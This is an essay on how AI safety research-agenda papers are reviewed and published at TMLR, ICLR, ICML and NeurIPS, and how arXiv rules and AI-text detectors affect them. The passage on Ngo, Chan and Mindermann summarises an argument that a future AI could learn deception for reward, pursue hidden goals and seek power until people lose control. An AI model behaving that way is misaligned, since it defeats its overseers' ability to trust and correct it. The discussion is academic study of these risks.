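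Casper and colleagues called the tradeoff between the cost and quality of human feedback fundamental, because budgets are always finite. That label seems wrong, or at least unhelpful. Any method that needs data from people faces the same tradeoff, so switching to another one would not remove it. They did acknowledge that many of RLHF's problems are broader problems in machine learning.

The preprint states that better practice can reduce many of the fundamental problems, then adds that "they could be fully addressed with RLHF". The rest of the paper makes sense only if this should read "could not", so one missing word reverses the claim.

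Elsewhere the claims are modest. Some research had found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, but Casper and colleagues wrote that the exact cause was unclear. They were also unsure how much RLHF contributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and how feasible it would be for an evaluator to plant a backdoor. A paper with no experiments of its own can pass TMLR's test of evidence by limiting its claims in this way to what the evidence supports.

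### A certificate for the survey

TMLR accepted the paper and gave it a Survey Certification, according to the journal's notice, *Survey Certification*. Action editors propose this label for exceptionally thorough or insightful surveys, and at least one editor-in-chief must approve it. In the same notice, TMLR gave the label to a survey on detecting AI-written text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the more conventional survey of the subject, later received it too.

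TMLR has labels for surveys, replications, papers of unusual quality and papers by its best reviewers, but none for a good set of open problems. The official praise therefore went to the paper's survey of existing work. An editor who admired the open problems just as much would have had no separate way to record that.

Acceptance also doesn't show whether any reviewer asked for experiments. It means that an editor was satisfied with the evidence after hearing from at least three reviewers. A paper could have been accepted even if a reviewer asked for experiments and the authors narrowed a claim instead.

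Outside the journal, a commenter on the Alignment Forum announcement of *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* listed relevant papers that the survey had missed, including some of the commenter's own. An author thanked the commenter and promised to consider adding each one. The commenter was treating the paper as a survey, and a missing citation is a more natural complaint about a survey than a missing baseline.

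### From the journal to a conference poster

In 2025 Casper and colleagues had a poster at ICLR for a paper already published in TMLR. ICLR was running a pilot programme for presenting selected TMLR papers at the conference. The ICLR website lists the paper as "2025 Poster", so somebody who finds it there could easily mistake it for an ordinary conference submission.

In the pilot's first year, ICLR (2023) invited only papers with a Featured or Outstanding Certification, TMLR's labels for very high quality, so a Survey Certification alone would not have been enough. For 2025 ICLR widened the programme to about 100 papers. TMLR had been asking each paper's editor whether it was suitable for ICLR, and the organisers combined the answers with the reviews, the reviewers' scores and any Featured or Outstanding Certification. A paper had to be no more than two years old, which the RLHF paper was,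 and its authors could not have presented it at a similar conference before.

The invitation suggests that people in the field thought the paper belonged at a major conference. The organisers relied on TMLR's judgments, so the invitation doesn't show whether ICLR's main-track reviewers would have accepted the paper.

A permanent journal-to-conference track, run jointly by NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, has since replaced the pilot. The track began as an experiment with papers from an older journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The conferences' *Announcement of new NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track* offered those papers places at conferences in 2022 and 2023. TMLR joined in October 2025 and introduced the J2C (journal-to-conference) Certification, which depends on whether the editor and reviewers think a paper suits the track.

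Under the current rules, published by ICLR, a TMLR paper needs a J2C, Featured or Outstanding Certification to be presented at a conference. Its authors choose one of the three conferences, each with up to 150 places. Nobody reviews the paper again, and it does not appear in the conference's proceedings. A Survey Certification is still not enough by itself, so an agenda paper also needs its reviewers and editor to think that a conference audience should see it.

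### Other agenda papers in TMLR

The RLHF paper was one of several such papers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) appeared as a preprint in April 2024, and TMLR (2024) announced its acceptance that September. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) covered research on the computations inside neural networks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and colleagues, 2025) covered technical work that helps governments and others to oversee AI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which Casper wrote with another group of colleagues, covered models that anyone can download.

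| Paper | What it offers | Year in TMLR |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, on RLHF | Problems at each step, labelled tractable or fundamental | 2023 |
| Anwar and colleagues | 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions | 2024 |
| Reuel and colleagues | A "taxonomy and incomplete catalog" of open problems | 2025 |
| Sharkey and colleagues | A "forward-facing review" of methods, their uses and related social questions | 2025 |
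| Casper and colleagues, on open-weight models | 16 technical challenges | 2026 |

*Foundational Challenges* is the most explicit about being an agenda, and one of its headings is "Why This Agenda?" It has about 11 research questions per challenge. TMLR's test of evidence is hard to apply to questions, because they can't be true or false. But most questions rest on assumptions. For example, asking how to stop a model from hiding its goals assumes that models have goals and might hide them. A reviewer can ask for evidence that such assumptions hold and that a challenge is still open, without asking for an answer to the question.

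TMLR gave *Foundational Challenges* a Survey Certification and an Expert Certification. The Expert Certification means only that one of the paper's authors is a highly rated TMLR reviewer.

TMLR (2025) also gave *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* a Survey Certification. The paper's abstract cautiously offers problems that the field "may benefit from prioritizing". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which received the same certification according to another notice from TMLR (2025), says in its abstract that its list is incomplete. Both statements are easy to defend. A claim of completeness would invite objections, because nobody could show that a list of open problems in a young field is complete. But the cautious wording gives a reader with time for only one problem less help in choosing it.

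According to the Alignment Forum announcement of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put the paper together on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, which also paid for the SafeBench prizes. The paper combined the views of about 30 researchers from 18 organisations and did not necessarily represent the views of any one of them.

TMLR requires every author to take full responsibility for everything in a published paper. This is compatible with the disclaimer, since an author can vouch for a paper's accuracy without sharing all of its priorities. But the disclaimer means that when a paper signed by 29 experts recommends a problem, readers can't assume that all of them, or even most, would recommend it.

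Some people worked on several of the five papers, so the acceptances are not independent evidence of how TMLR treats agenda papers. Stephen Casper is an author of at least four, and *Foundational Challenges* shares seven of its 42 authors with the earlier RLHF paper. People who had already published an agenda paper in TMLR knew what the journal would accept, which makes the later acceptances less surprising. A group without that experience might have had more trouble.

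### An argument accepted by ICLR

The best example from a conference with ordinary review criteria is *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024), a position paper that ICLR published as a regular conference paper. The paper argued that future AI systems could become dangerous if developers trained them the same way as the most capable current models.

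Ngo and colleagues wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which did not exist and so could not be tested. They argued that an AGI could learn to act deceptively because deception earned it more reward, could develop goals that it would still pursue in unfamiliar situations, and could seek power to achieve those goals. They connected each step to how developers already trained models, and reviewed early evidence for it. They then outlined how people might permanently lose control of such systems, and surveyed research that might prevent this.

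Much of the argument depends on claiming only that an AGI *could* deceive people, since nobody had the evidence to claim that it *will*. The weaker claim is much easier to support, but a great many things could happen, so it is interesting only if the paper explains how. This paper did, and a machine learning researcher could accept or reject the explanation one step at a time. The argument about RLHF and misleading answers has the same strength.

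A reviewer could still have asked for experiments, since researchers can look for deception or odd generalization in smaller models. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann evidently thought such results mattered, since they later revised the paper to add more direct evidence that other researchers had published by early 2025. ICLR had already accepted the paper without that evidence.

The acceptance shows that ICLR's main track could accept an argument without new experiments. It is weaker evidence about agenda papers, because this paper defends a view and leaves its research directions to the end. It also doesn't show that publication was easy. The preprint appeared in 2022 and the conference version in 2024, so the paper could have been rejected earlier, but the dates alone don't establish whether it was.

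### Rejections are harder to find

All of these papers were accepted. A fair test of how reviewers treat agenda papers would also include rejected ones, but none with public reviews has turned up.

TMLR keeps rejected papers and their reviews online, but it never publishes papers that an editor rejects before review. Agenda papers are especially likely to be rejected at that stage, so many may be missing from the public record. TMLR tells editors that they can question whether a submission fits the journal's scope or has enough technical depth, and an editor who disliked agenda papers could easily object to one on either ground.

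Even papers that TMLR rejects after review are hard to trace. They stay anonymous unless their authors identify themselves, and authors who do so can't resubmit a revised version. A resubmission must include a link to the rejected version, but only the action editor sees the link. TMLR could therefore have rejected one of the accepted agenda papers the first time without most readers knowing.

Nobody can calculate an acceptance rate without knowing how many papers were rejected. Five acceptances from six submissions would mean that TMLR readily publishes agenda papers on AI safety, while five from sixty would mean that it is highly selective. In that case, the five may have been accepted more for their long surveys or well-known authors than because TMLR is generally willing to publish papers without experiments.

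## 2024 to 2026: Conference tracks for position papers

TMLR has published agenda papers mainly as surveys. ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Both tracks judge a paper on its argument, so they seem well suited to papers without experiments. Kiri Wagstaff, who chaired ICML's first position track, had published such a paper at ICML in 2012.

### Wagstaff's challenges

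*Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) argued that machine learning research had lost touch with the problems that inspired it. Of the 152 papers ICML had published the year before, 148 included experiments (97%, misprinted in the paper as 93%). Of those 148, 34 used only artificial data or datasets from one popular public archive, and only one interpreted its results in terms of the field that the data came from. Researchers had competed for years to improve classification on the archive's iris and mushroom datasets, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

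Wagstaff's objection was that an accuracy score leaves out what the accuracy is for, not that papers ran experiments. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%. She partly blamed reviewers, who rarely asked what an improvement was worth outside machine learning and often recognised only a new algorithm or a new theoretical analysis as a contribution.

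Wagstaff then set the field six "Impact Challenges", which included saving $100 million through better decisions, halving cybersecurity break-ins and saving a life through a diagnosis. In 1992 Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, had published his own list of challenges to "put the fun back into machine learning". Wagstaff's challenges have clearer criteria for success than the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), though it could be hard to prove that machine learning deserves the credit for some results, such as averting a conflict between nations through better translation. She gave only general advice on how to meet the challenges, so a graduate student looking for a project would get more help from the 2016 paper.

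Wagstaff wrote that her paper contained no algorithms, theorems, experiments or results. ICML still published it in its 2012 proceedings, and she thanked three anonymous reviewers. ICML had no position track that year, so a paper without experiments could evidently be accepted without one. This was probably rare, since by Wagstaff's count only four of the previous year's 152 papers had no experiments, and some of those may have been pure theory.

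### ICML from 2024 to 2026

Kolter, Heller and colleagues (2023) explained in *ICML 2024* that they were adding a position paper track because many of the field's most important discussions were happening outside technical papers. Wagstaff (2023) suggested topics in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* that included research priorities for machine learning and the concerns of the AI safety community, so researchers could reasonably have read the call as inviting agenda papers on AI safety.

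ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 75 position papers and more than 2,600 main-track papers. ICML (2025) lists 73 position papers and 3,260 main-track papers. The main track accepted 27.5% of submissions in 2024 and 27% in 2025, but neither fact sheet gives the number of position papers submitted, so the acceptance rate for position papers can't be calculated from them. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports 24,661 main-track submissions and 6,552 acceptances, again about 27%, and has no figures for position papers.

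The position paper track at ICML 2024 was small, but according to the Vector Institute's *Vector researchers are presenting more than 50 papers at ICML 2024* (2024), one of its papers, about privacy in machine learning, received one of the conference's Best Paper awards.

### The NeurIPS pilot

NeurIPS was much more selective. *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reported 657 submissions, of which the organisers rejected 140 before review. NeurIPS (2025) later put the total at nearly 700. After withdrawals and early rejections, 496 papers remained, and NeurIPS accepted 40 of them, or 8%. The main track accepted about a quarter of its submissions that year.

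The organisers of the NeurIPS pilot track accepted few papers so they could give each one more publicity, and they rejected some that had high scores. A rejection from the pilot is therefore weak evidence that reviewers disliked a paper. NeurIPS acknowledged complaints that the track was too exclusive and recommended a higher acceptance rate.

Reviewing also went badly. NeurIPS (2026) reported that around 35% of reviewers had been unresponsive. The organisers had to find emergency reviewers, and decisions came so late that some authors missed the deadlines for submitting elsewhere. Authors could not reply to their reviewers, because NeurIPS had replaced the usual rebuttal with a survey that asked, among other things, how they would revise the paper. This particularly disadvantaged papers without experiments, whose authors would have had weeks at TMLR to persuade a doubtful reviewer.

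Many people thought the pilot was biased against technical topics. The organisers had rejected what Engelhardt and Gorman called "semi-technical papers", which typically urged the field to adopt the authors' own method and offered benchmark results as evidence. Those results would have helped in the main track. NeurIPS defended these rejections but conceded that its reviewers' expertise might have been skewed. The organisers also did not select some excellent papers that required specialised knowledge. This could be a problem for an agenda paper that discusses distance measures and importance weighting.

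For 2026, NeurIPS brought back discussion between authors and reviewers, and planned to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with its other tracks. This should help technical papers, though some of the new reviewers may be more used to judging experiments than arguments. NeurIPS also promised to give more weight to how well authors argue, not just to whether a paper is likely to start a discussion.

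The track received 969 submissions in 2026, almost 50% more than the year before. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of them because of AI-written text. Decisions on the rest were due on 24 September, but the October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) doesn't give an acceptance figure, and none has turned up elsewhere. The organisers had said they wanted acceptance rates to be more consistent across tracks. If they accepted a quarter of the remaining 791 papers, the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, would have about 200 position papers.

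### The 2026 criteria

ICML and NeurIPS both want a clear position, but they differ on what else a paper needs.

| | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | States the position and starts with "Position:" | States the position |
| Central claim | Non-obvious, falsifiable and defensible against credible alternatives | Clear enough to sum up in less than three sentences |
| Support | Clear reasoning, with evidence where appropriate | Reasoning, experiments, a synthesis of literature or methods from other disciplines |
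| Importance | The position matters, for example because of its impact or timeliness | The paper makes a new and rigorous contribution to a debate of current interest |
| Opposing views | Compulsory section in the main text | Optional section |
| Next steps | Plausible steps, and who should take them | No such criterion |
| Unsuitable papers | Technical papers with a minor persuasive element; unsupported opinion | Literature reviews; papers that clearly fit another track |

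NeurIPS also asks authors to explain, in up to 250 words, why their paper belongs in the position track.

ICML has become less welcoming to agenda papers since its first call. In 2024 reviewers had to judge whether a paper's topic was important and likely to inspire discussion, whereas in 2026 they have to apply those criteria to its position. The requirement that a position be non-obvious and falsifiable is more recent and does not appear in the corresponding passage of the 2025 call. The list of suggested topics, which is not exhaustive, no longer includes research priorities or AI safety.

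### Would *Concrete Problems* get in?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would not meet the requirements of either call because its title states no position. Engelhardt and Gorman treated a title that didn't reflect a paper's argument as a reason to reject the paper before review. Amodei and colleagues could easily have changed the title, but they would first have had to decide which of their opinions was the main one.

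If "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had to state a single position, the best candidate would probably be that researchers can study AI accidents now, using ordinary machine learning methods on existing systems. That is short enough for the NeurIPS position paper track. It was far from obvious in 2016, when MIRI wanted theory to come first, but the gridworlds, Safety Gym and much later work had made it obvious by 2026. It would now be hard to publish as a position because so many people have acted on it.

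The falsifiability requirement is harder to meet. It's difficult to imagine any result that would refute the position "these five problems deserve work". "Researchers can make progress on these problems with existing systems" is easier to test, because ten years of failed experiments would count against it. The paper's prediction that reward hacking will become more common is also testable, but ICML requires the position itself to be falsifiable, so one prediction about one of the five problems would not be enough.

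Claims about what researchers should do are rarely falsifiable in the strict sense, because they depend on values as well as facts. ICML gives "Position: Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning" as an example of a suitable title. Evidence could show that such research has found nothing, but whether to stop it also depends on how much a small chance of success is worth. ICML presumably means that a reader should be able to say what evidence or argument would count against the position. An agenda paper can meet that standard by explaining why its problems should come before others.

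The long reviews of earlier work in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could count against it at NeurIPS, which excludes literature reviews from its position paper track. Raji and Dobbe treated the 2016 paper as a survey, and a NeurIPS organiser might do the same. However, NeurIPS allows a paper to synthesise literature in support of a position. It found a paper on Bayesian deep learning close to a review, but that paper still suits the track because it takes a clear stance on where the field should go. The length of a review seems to matter less than whether it supports a claim. Amodei and colleagues would have had to cut theirs heavily in any case to fit the NeurIPS limit of nine pages.

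ICML would also want a section on opposing views. Amodei and colleagues explained why they were setting extreme scenarios aside, but they did not set out MIRI's case for theory and answer it. They would do much better on next steps, because they proposed experiments for machine learning researchers in more detail than most position papers probably do. For example, they suggested hiding the reward in 90% of episodes and seeing how fast the agent learns.

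ICML would probably reject the paper as written for its title and missing section alone. The paper would have a better chance at NeurIPS if it were shorter and had a new title, provided the organisers didn't consider it a review paper.

### Turning a list into a position

Judging by its examples, NeurIPS welcomes a research agenda in a position paper as long as the agenda follows from a claim. Wagstaff's 2012 paper, one of these examples, is a good model. It argues that researchers should judge machine learning by its effects on the world, and its six challenges illustrate what this would mean in practice. Another example, *Position: Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (2025), qualifies as a position paper because it offers "a broader critique and agenda for the field".

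Some agenda papers would be easier than others to turn into position papers. Casper and colleagues had already argued that companies should disclose more about how they use RLHF. They could have called the paper "Position: Developers Should Disclose How They Train Models on Human Feedback" and given RLHF's problems as their reasons. This title would make clear who has to act and what they have to do, and an opponent could reply that disclosure would help competitors or attackers.

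The 2016 list would need a more contentious thesis, such as "Position: Safety Researchers Should Work on Side Effects before Reward Hacking". A critic could answer that commercial models already cheat on tasks, whereas few robots cause side effects such as broken vases. The authors would then have to compare the two problems, which *Concrete Problems* avoided by recommending all five. Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, asked which open problems the field should focus on more, "Or less?" Researchers who write agenda papers usually name only the problems that deserve more focus.

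The comparison would help readers choose a research topic, but the thesis could leave too little space for the rest of the paper. A reader interested in safe exploration has little reason to read an argument about side effects and reward hacking, and five sets of proposed experiments would not fit in nine pages. Authors who want to keep the whole list can still submit it to TMLR as a survey.

### Position papers on AI safety

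ICML has accepted position papers on AI safety both with and without experiments. In 2025 it selected *Position: AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work* for a talk, according to dblp's index of that year's position papers, *42nd ICML 2025* (2025). In the paper, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty argued that the field pays too little attention to what AI will do to jobs and incomes. They drew on economic theory and ran no experiments on AI systems. The paper's title sets a priority for the whole field, unlike the title of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

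In *Position: A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies promise to protect research done in good faith. They were concerned that companies could suspend or sue outside researchers who test models for flaws. They ran no experiments, and their evidence came largely from the companies' own policies.

*Position: TrustLLM: Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2024), by contrast, is mostly experimental. Huang, Sun and colleagues tested 16 language models on more than 30 datasets, covering truthfulness, safety, fairness and other qualities. The title starts with "Position" but doesn't state one. Under the 2026 rules, it might look more like a technical paper with a minor persuasive element.

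These three papers show that ICML did not require experiments, and that a large set of experiments did not rule a paper out, at least in the first year. They are too few to show how common experiments are in the track.

### Contribution types in the NeurIPS main track

In 2026 NeurIPS also changed how reviewers judge main-track papers. Authors now choose one of five contribution types, and reviewers interpret the usual criteria accordingly. The choice is final after submission. Most papers fall under "General", and "Use-Inspired" is for work designed around a real need outside machine learning. The other three types are more relevant to papers with few or no experiments.

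Theory papers make their main contribution through proofs. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, a theory paper "shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments", and reviewers should look mainly at whether the mathematics is correct and the assumptions are appropriate. A new formal definition can count as a significant contribution, so a paper that defined side effects precisely and proved something about them might qualify, but one that only explained in prose why they are hard to define would not.

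**Concept and Feasibility** papers present a highly novel idea that is too big to validate in one paper. An agenda paper might fit this category, and NeurIPS allows authors to support their claims with a combination of "empirical, analytical, and conceptual arguments". But NeurIPS requires strong support, whereas it says workshop submissions may support an idea only partially. The guidelines also refer to "the specific evaluations included in the submission", so NeurIPS seems to expect some evaluations.

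Both examples that NeurIPS gives for this type include experiments. One introduced capsule networks, a new kind of neural network, and showed that they worked on variations of a standard set of handwritten digits, though it left many possible uses and designs unexplored. Amodei and colleagues had no new method to test in this way, and they offered five problems instead of one big idea.

**Negative Results** papers show that something doesn't work or isn't true, without having to offer a remedy. One of the NeurIPS examples proves that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. Agenda papers sometimes make similar arguments, such as that every known penalty for side effects fails in some cases. However, NeurIPS requires a negative result to be surprising and to rest on proofs or on careful experiments informed by theory. Casper and colleagues could have submitted one of RLHF's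 "fundamental" limitations as a negative result if they had proved that no version of RLHF could overcome it. Their reasons for calling the limitations fundamental were informal and probably would not have been enough.

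## October 2025 to 2026: arXiv's new rule and AI-written submissions

Authors who couldn't get a paper without experiments into a conference track could post it on arXiv, whether or not they later sought peer review. On 31 October 2025 arXiv largely ended that option in computer science. *Attention Authors*, a post by arXiv's Kat Boboris, announced that review articles and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before the computer science section will consider them. Authors must send proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

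arXiv adopted the rule because it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, it called many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues". A good agenda paper consists almost entirely of such discussion, so the rule may apply to it even though the complaint doesn't.

arXiv also maintained that the rule wasn't new. According to The Decoder, it said that reviews and position papers had never been among its official content types and that moderators had let some in at their discretion. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, called the announcement a change in practice whatever arXiv called it. That seems right, since authors who used to have a fair chance without peer review now have very little.

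An older line in arXiv's policies could be worse for agenda papers. *Policies for specific content types* lists "Proposals for future research", along with opinion pieces, among the content arXiv typically does not accept. The line was there by April 2025. A strict moderator could have cited it to reject any agenda paper, though moderators evidently let the best-known ones through.

Acceptance at a workshop doesn't satisfy the new rule, because arXiv considers workshop review generally less rigorous than ordinary peer review. If a moderator classed Raji and Dobbe's workshop critique as a position paper today, its workshop acceptance would not meet the requirement. The rule exempts ordinary research on the social effects of technology, such as a study measuring how chatbots affect hiring. An essay urging the field to study hiring would still need prior review.

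### Delay, and who bears it

The most common objection is that peer review is slow. TMLR's nine-week review time is for short papers, and agenda papers tend to be long, though submissions are public during review.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section and co-signed the 2015 open letter on robust AI, discussed the rule on X. *Pre-prints without peer review*, a CSPaper forum post by the anonymous user root, collected some of the replies. One researcher thought that workshop acceptance should be enough for a preprint server. Another wanted a separate category for review and position papers that haven't been peer reviewed. A third commenter pointed out that many excellent long surveys will never appear in a journal or conference because of page limits, so the rule would exclude them permanently.

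The rule probably disadvantages junior authors and people without a well-known employer the most. Google and OpenAI could announce *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on their own websites, but a graduate student can't do that. The Stanford Digital Repository offered to host papers that the rule keeps off arXiv and give each one a permanent identifier, but only for Stanford authors. However, the old system also disadvantaged newcomers. 404 Media reported that arXiv had been accepting reviews when they were of academic interest and came from a known researcher. Anonymous review at TMLR is fairer in at least one respect, because reviewers aren't told who wrote the paper.

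arXiv's reply to all this is that it can't check quality itself. Its moderators are volunteers, and it wants them to spend their time on research papers, which authors can still post without peer review. This explains why arXiv needs a filter, but not why a separate unreviewed category wouldn't do. Somebody would still have to keep nonsense out of that category, which may be the reason.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) raises a more theoretical objection. It models a literature in which some papers merely repeat an AI system's opinion, and in which an AI summary reports whatever most papers conclude. Let *s* be the share of papers that repeat the AI, *q* the chance that a careful paper gets the right answer, and *r* the chance that reviewers accept a paper that disagrees with the AI. When the AI is wrong, the careful papers outvote it only if

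*s* < 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)).

If *q* is 0.8, then on a server without peer review, where *r* is 1, the careful papers win as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers repeat the AI. If reviewers accept only half of the dissenting papers, the limit drops to about 17%. When arXiv requires peer review, any bias the reviewers have also affects which papers it posts. The argument assumes that reviewers are biased towards the AI's opinion. It also applies better to surveys that answer a factual question than to lists of problems, which don't have a right answer to vote on.

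### The three main papers under the rule

A contact at arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that the first filter checks only a paper's title and abstract, and that a human moderator then decides on any paper it flags. How the rule applies to the three main papers is therefore a separate question from how a moderator would have judged them.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is the easiest case. Hendrycks and colleagues labelled it a position paper, and no journal or conference seems ever to have accepted it, so a literal reading of the rule would have kept it off arXiv permanently. A lenient moderator might have ignored the label, since most of the paper is a list of problems, but the paper would then have looked a lot like a proposal for future research.

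The RLHF paper describes itself as a survey. Casper and colleagues posted it in July 2023, and TMLR accepted it later that year. Under the rule, they would have had to wait for the acceptance, a delay of at most five months.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is harder to classify. The title doesn't suggest a survey or a position paper, but the abstract, which presents five research problems, also includes a promise to "review previous work", and that might be enough to trigger the filter. Under the new rule, a moderator who agreed with Raji and Dobbe that the paper is a survey would have asked for proof of peer review, and there is no sign that the authors had any. Another moderator could have called it a research article and let it through. In 2016 moderators had the discretion to accept a good review by known researchers, and this paper was a safe choice. The new rule leaves them much less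 discretion, although arXiv says only that papers without proof are "likely" to be rejected.

Without arXiv, people would still have read the three papers, because each was also announced elsewhere, but the papers would have lacked the usual permanent public record.

In 2026, TMLR published the agenda paper on open-weight models by Casper and another group. The rule favours this route because acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal is the proof that arXiv wants. A group without Casper's record at TMLR might prefer an institution's own website or a forum. The number of safety agendas that the rule has delayed or diverted is unknown because arXiv's data on declined submissions aren't public. Elazar and Antoniak asked for the data and didn't get them.

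### How many reviews are AI-written?

arXiv gave no figures for AI-written reviews when it announced the rule, so Elazar and Antoniak produced some. They used a language model to separate reviews, including surveys and position papers, from other papers on the basis of titles and abstracts. They then ran two detectors of AI-written text on both groups. In computer science in 2025, the commercial detector Pangram flagged 43.3% of reviews and 23.3% of other papers.

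arXiv was therefore right that reviews are more likely to be AI-written. But there are far more papers of other kinds. Elazar and Antoniak estimated that 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers in 2025 were AI-written. (Both counts are lower than their own percentages and totals imply, but the ratio is about six to one either way.) They concluded that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

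That conclusion is a little too strong. By their figures, reviews are about 8% of computer science papers but 15% of the AI-written ones. Turning away reviews therefore catches about twice as many AI-written papers as turning away the same number of papers at random, which is a modest benefit. The rule's value also depends on how long each paper takes to judge, which nobody outside arXiv has measured.

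A paper with a flagged abstract may not be entirely AI-written, since the abstract is the easiest part to hand over to a chatbot. When Elazar and Antoniak checked the full text of papers with flagged abstracts, Pangram flagged only 58% of them.

The rule affects some subjects much more than others. Reviews make up 49.2% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category, 5.7% in Machine Learning and 2.4% in Computer Vision. Among subject headings in the OpenAlex index, "Safety Research" has the highest share of reviews, 59.7%, though it is not specific to AI safety. Elazar and Antoniak warned that Computers and Society could lose half its papers. This is an upper limit, because authors can still post reviews that a journal or conference has accepted.

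### The NeurIPS screening

NeurIPS checked submissions to its 2026 position paper track directly for AI-written text. Authors could use AI in their research but had to write the paper themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similar minor work. The track's chairs argued that AI-written text has little benefit in a paper that consists of argument, and that reviewers are left to check whether the authors meant what it says.

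NeurIPS used Pangram, which divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each one contains AI-generated text. If the probability is above 0.75, Pangram flags the window. The paper's score is

flagged windows / all windows.

A paper can therefore score 100% even if a person wrote part of it. Suppose a 6,000-word paper has 20 windows of 300 words, and in each window AI wrote 200 words and a person wrote 100. Pangram could flag all 20 windows, for a score of 100%. With 100-word windows, it would ideally flag 40 of 60, for a score of 67%.

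With the default windows, 28.2% of the 969 submissions scored 100% and 42.7% scored at least 90%. When the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words, the share scoring at least 90% dropped to 12.7%.

Some of that drop reflects lower sensitivity, because short passages are harder to judge. The chairs tested this on ten "position papers" generated by ChatGPT. All ten scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven reached 90% with the smaller ones. If AI had written every paper in the 42.7% entirely, and the scores had fallen as they did in the test, around 30% of submissions should still have reached 90%. Only 12.7% did, which suggests that many of these papers mixed human and AI writing. Ten test papers are too few to support a more precise conclusion.

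There is good evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes ordinary academic prose for AI text. It gave scores below 50% to all of the 159 papers tested from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability, which were written before ChatGPT existed. The evidence is weaker for human writing corrected by AI, which the policy allowed. That test used one passage of about 100 words from each of ten papers, and Pangram flagged none of the passages after AI had proofread or lightly copy-edited them. With only ten papers, the true rate of false alarms could still be one in five.

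The chairs then set their thresholds:

| Score | Further condition | Submissions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejection |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected submission, or had sent several solo papers with at least one above the threshold | 79 | Rejection |
| At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejection |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejection unless the authors sent proof by 15 June |

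The first three rows are the 178 rejections (18.4% of submissions), which authors normally couldn't appeal. The other 123 are 12.7% of submissions, coincidentally the same percentage as scored at least 90%. Their authors had to supply a version history with one draft from before they used AI and another from just after, and show that AI had added nothing of substance. Honest authors who had kept no old drafts would have had trouble doing this.

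The second row is the hardest to defend. Of two papers that both scored 85%, one could get an appeal while the other could not, because one of its co-authors had a different paper rejected. The earlier rejection is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it is evidence about the co-author more than about the paper.

Critics also objected to the detector itself. PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* summarises a complaint from a researcher whose paper NeurIPS had rejected. The researcher argued that NeurIPS had relied on a proprietary detector without calibrating it. To show that a high score proves little, the researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs, without accusing them of using AI, and got scores from 24% to 69%.

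All of these scores are below 80%, so the chairs' papers would not have been rejected under the main thresholds. But a paper that scored 69% and came with a declaration of no AI use would have fallen under the third row. If a person wrote that paper unaided, the 22 rejections in that row look unreliable. The other 156 rejections were based on higher scores, so this comparison gives much less reason to doubt them.

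### Missing experiments or cheap text

arXiv's announcement linked the two explicitly. In the passage that 404 Media quoted, it said that AI had made papers fast and easy to write, "especially papers not introducing new research results". The absence of new results was a sign that a paper might have been cheap to produce. arXiv wasn't asking authors to add experiments. A position paper without any can go up once ICML accepts it, and a theory paper can go up with no review at all.

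NeurIPS found some support for using this sign. In a sample of 2026 submissions to its evaluations and datasets track, where papers need data, 9.3% scored at least 90% with the default windows, compared with 42.7% in the position track. But the datasets figure was only 0.8% a year earlier. Papers with data are also becoming easier to write, so a rule that singles out reviews and position papers will cover less of the problem each year.

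arXiv's later measures no longer single them out. In May 2026 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year for submitting obviously AI-generated work. The test, as CERN Courier (2026) quoted arXiv's scientific director Steinn Sigurðsson, is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist. Then, on 1 October, arXiv limited the rate of submissions in every category. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap and reported 40,363 submissions that September, about twice as many as two years before. Avasthi (2026), a critic of both rules, gives the limit as two new papers a month, with rejected ones counting towards it. Avasthi objected that the capacity of volunteer moderators now determines how much science enters the record. This applies to an experimenter with a fast laboratory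 as much as to someone with a list of open problems.

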